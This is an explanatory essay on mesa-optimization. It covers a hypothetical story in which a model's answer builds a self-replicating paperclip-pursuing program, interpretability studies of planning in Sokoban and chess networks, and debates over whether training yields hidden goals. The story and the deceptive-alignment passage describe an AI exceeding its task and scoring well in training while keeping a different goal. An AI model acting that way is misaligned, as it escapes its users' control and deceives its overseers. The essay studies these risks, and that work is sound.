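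The user reads the program and doesn't run it. In an alternative ending, the user runs it, and some of the model's answers add improvements to the program, such as a shared record of results and a way to shut down inefficient copies. The program grows into a large, coordinated system that pursues paperclips. The model had learned to give good answers, and this was one, but nothing in its training had rewarded it for building such a system.

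In 2011, Tallinn had worried that someone might write a small master program that asks Karnofsky's tool for the best action and carries it out. In this story, the tool itself proposes the master program. Telling the model not to call itself doesn't help much, because it then suggests getting another model.

The post concludes that the danger comes from being very good at general tasks, which makes dangerous plans easy to find. An agent usually carries out such a plan, but the agent itself doesn't have to be intelligent. A few badly written scripts are enough if they repeatedly query a capable model for the next step.

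The main objection in the comments on *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* was that the ability to optimize can't be separated from agency as cleanly as the post does, because plans run into surprises and a system has to think while it acts, not just beforehand. The critic also found the post closer to a story than an argument. Its author replied that the program in the story does request each action as it runs, and that being able to suggest a good next action still differs from being the agent that takes it. The critic then admitted that they hadn't read the post very carefully and might have misunderstood it, but still objected to the reply's position.

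The reply answers the objection as far as the story goes, since the model supplies the thinking at every step and the program supplies the persistence. But the story also requires the model to judge what to do partway through a plan, and predicting ordinary text may not teach it to do that well.

Another commenter pointed out that many highly optimized answers are harmless, such as a perfect measurement of a piece of wood, which is just a number. The author agreed that this example is harmless and said the reason is that the question leaves so little freedom in the answer. This resembles Yudkowsky's condition that a search should cover a range too narrow to contain a daemon, but applies it to a model's answers.

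The only safeguard in the story is a person who reads the program and decides not to run it. A commenter noted that programmers were already connecting GPT-3 to their computers' command lines. Software that lets a language model run its own commands has since become common.

### Planning in a network that plays Sokoban

The best evidence from inside game-playing networks is about planning and search. Such evidence does not show that a network has a goal of its own, and even if a study finds one, that goal may match what training rewarded.

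Some of the evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small maze. The player can't pull a box back, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. The network learned by trial and error, earning points for putting boxes on targets and for finishing levels. Its designers gave it no planning program and no model of the game. Earlier work had found that it solves more levels with extra time before its first move. Six extra steps raise its success rate by 4.7 percent.

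In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) studied a version of the network with 1.29 million parameters. They trained a probe, a simple statistical model, to predict from the network's internal activity which way a box would later move from each square. The probe was more than 90 percent accurate up to 50 steps ahead.

A probe can pick up information that the network never uses, so the researchers altered the network's internal activity to make the probe predict a different direction, and checked whether the box then went that way. It did 49.3 percent of the time on average. Many of the failures were moves that would have trapped the box. When they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked, the figure rose to 82.5 percent.

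The network also sometimes walked in circles before making a push it could not undo. The plan that the probe read out changed 60 percent faster during these circles than at other times, so the network was apparently using the delay to improve the plan.

Taufeeque and colleagues distinguished between having a plan, which is a sequence of future actions, and searching, which means generating several plans, comparing their predicted results and choosing the best. They were confident that the network had plans, but concluded with low confidence that it did not search. They couldn't find any place where it stored how good each competing plan was, and the benefit of extra computing time was unrelated to how much work a standard search algorithm needed on the same levels.

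*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a concurrent study on simpler levels, also found plans inside such a network and used them to steer it. The paper presents this as the first evidence from a network's internals, rather than its behavior, that an agent trained without a model of its environment can learn to plan.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, then worked out much of the mechanism. The network keeps 96 grids of numbers, each the size of the board. In 59 of them, a high number on a square means a box or the player will leave that square in a particular direction. The network extends these paths square by square, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. When a path hits an obstacle, negative numbers spread back along it and erase its last few steps, which leaves room for another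 route. Where two paths conflict, the one with the higher numbers suppresses the other.

To test this account, they repeatedly erased what the 59 grids had stored from earlier steps, and the solve rate dropped by 57.6 percent. Doing the same to the other 37 grids lowered it by only 10.5 percent. Erasing 37 of the plan grids at random still lowered it by 41.3 percent, so the number of grids erased doesn't fully explain the difference. They found the same features in four other networks they had trained separately.

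This looks more like a search than the 2024 results did, because paths compete and one wins. Whether the network is therefore a mesa-optimizer depends on whether a path's strength counts as a score on an objective that the network represents. The 2019 definition is unclear about cases like this.

The results also don't reveal a wrong goal. Training rewarded the network for getting boxes onto targets, and it plans to do that. But a target appears in the network's input as a pink square, so a network whose goal was to put boxes on pink squares would have earned the same points. As with the red doors, someone would have to change the game to find out which goal the network has.

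### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess program with two parts, a neural network that suggests moves and a conventional search program that explores them. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network without the search program. They found that it internally represents good future moves and that, in some positions, its choice of move depends heavily on those representations. In positions where the network finds a single best line of play, their probe predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92 percent accuracy.

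They had deliberately chosen puzzles that are hard to solve without looking ahead, so we can't tell from the result how often the network looks ahead in ordinary play. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and consider more than one line, but that this varies greatly between positions.

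Hubinger and colleagues had guessed that a simple network would plausibly have to perform something like a tree search internally to play chess well, and Leela's network fits that guess fairly well. They had also suggested that a built-in search might reduce the need for a learned one. Leela's network learned to look ahead even though it already had a search program.

Leela's network may have learned to plan partly because of the search program. Training rewarded the network for predicting how often the search program would explore each move, so the network was learning to imitate a search. This is close to the worry about tasks that involve predicting people. It also makes Leela weaker evidence than the Sokoban network that planning can arise without a planner to copy.

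Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, asked whether the network acts on what it finds. They read off the move it would choose if it stopped after each of its 15 layers. In many puzzles, it had the right answer partway through and then replaced it. They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, nearly half of which had solutions that ended in checkmate.

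The look-ahead was working normally in these puzzles, so something else was overriding it. The solution involved a sacrifice in 87.3 percent of them, and the network chose a quiet move in 68.3 percent. The later layers increasingly favored safe play. When Sandmann and colleagues pushed the network's internal activity away from safe play, it solved 71.7 percent of the forgotten puzzles.

The network therefore departs from its training criterion in these positions, where the criterion would have put almost all the weight on the right move. The cause is probably a learned bias toward cautious moves, which works well in most positions. The departure doesn't come from look-ahead that serves a different goal, because the separate part of the network that estimates who will win rated the position after the right move higher than the position after the chosen move in 97 percent of the forgotten puzzles.

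Hubinger and colleagues had assumed that a mesa-optimizer's objective determines what it does. But in Leela's network, look-ahead is one of several influences, and the others can override it. Someone could therefore find a search inside a network, work out what it was searching for, and still be wrong about what the network would do.

### Arbital's two claims about existing networks

Yudkowsky wrote on Arbital that all the systems of the time seemed to be under too little optimization pressure to create daemons. The Sokoban and Leela results can't refute that, because the networks are newer than the page, but they show that producing a planner no longer takes enormous pressure. Taufeeque and colleagues detected a benefit from extra thinking time within the first 70 million steps of training, in a network that is tiny compared with a modern language model. Yudkowsky's definition includes daemons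 with harmless goals, so the Sokoban network is at least close to being a daemon.

His other claim was that a network with three layers, no loops and fewer than a trillion neurons would probably never contain a daemon. The Sokoban network has three layers, but it loops through them three times per move, which makes nine layers in sequence, and it carries the results over to the next move. Taufeeque and colleagues reported similar results for a single-layer version that runs once per move, so memory between moves can apparently make up for a lack of layers. Leela's network has no loops, but it has 15 layers.

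Both networks look ahead, but neither contradicts the claim, because each fits only part of Yudkowsky's description. Anyone who relies on his example for safety needs a network with both few layers and no loops.

### Whether training tends to produce optimizers

Some critics accept that networks can plan but doubt that training tends to give them a single goal. According to shard theory, training builds up many separate influences on behavior, called shards, each active in certain situations. Its proponents wrote that shards are not full subagents, and that most are optimizers only in the sense that a bacterium or a thermostat is one. An optimizer that simple doesn't make plans to keep its goal, even if the goal is wrong.

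ricraz, in *ricraz's shortform*, agreed that minds are made of simple parts but objected to the idea that they are "just" that. In this view there is a gradual range from rules of thumb to agents, and simple rules may combine into an agent that pursues goals by predicting consequences. The Sokoban network is a small example of simple parts producing a plan. Each of its extension rules does little more than lengthen a path by one square. It doesn't show that such parts would also settle on one goal and pursue it in every situation.

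Hubinger and colleagues had allowed for this criticism. They thought most networks at the time were probably collections of finely tuned rules of thumb, because developers used far more computation to train a network than to run it. They also assumed a search would give a network a coherent objective, but admitted it was unclear whether search was necessary or sufficient for one.

Another objection is that training would remove a hidden goal. A network that plots against its developers uses some of its parts for plotting, and gradient descent could raise the score by repurposing those parts. This resembles Christiano's reason for doubting that the smallest circuit could be a daemon. The usual answer is that an AI that understands its situation will score well during training whatever its final goal is, so the score does little to steer gradient descent toward one goal over another.

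The forgotten chess puzzles bear on this disagreement, although they don't involve plotting. Leela's habit of caution lowers its score in those positions, but training left the habit in place, presumably because it helps more often than it hurts. Gradient descent can therefore leave something in a network that is harmful in some situations if it is useful in others. A capacity for plotting might survive in the same way if it shared most of its parts with ordinary planning, but a part used only for plotting would not survive for this reason.

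Some people who build AI systems object more broadly that real models are far more psychologically complex than a machine that pursues one goal. They cite research on models' introspection and on the personas that models adopt. One reply is that the theory describes powerful agents, and current models are not yet powerful enough for it to predict their behavior. That may be true, but it also means that no evidence from current models could count against the theory. The reply becomes harder to defend as models improve, unless its defenders say how capable a model would have to be before its lack of a single goal counted against the theory.
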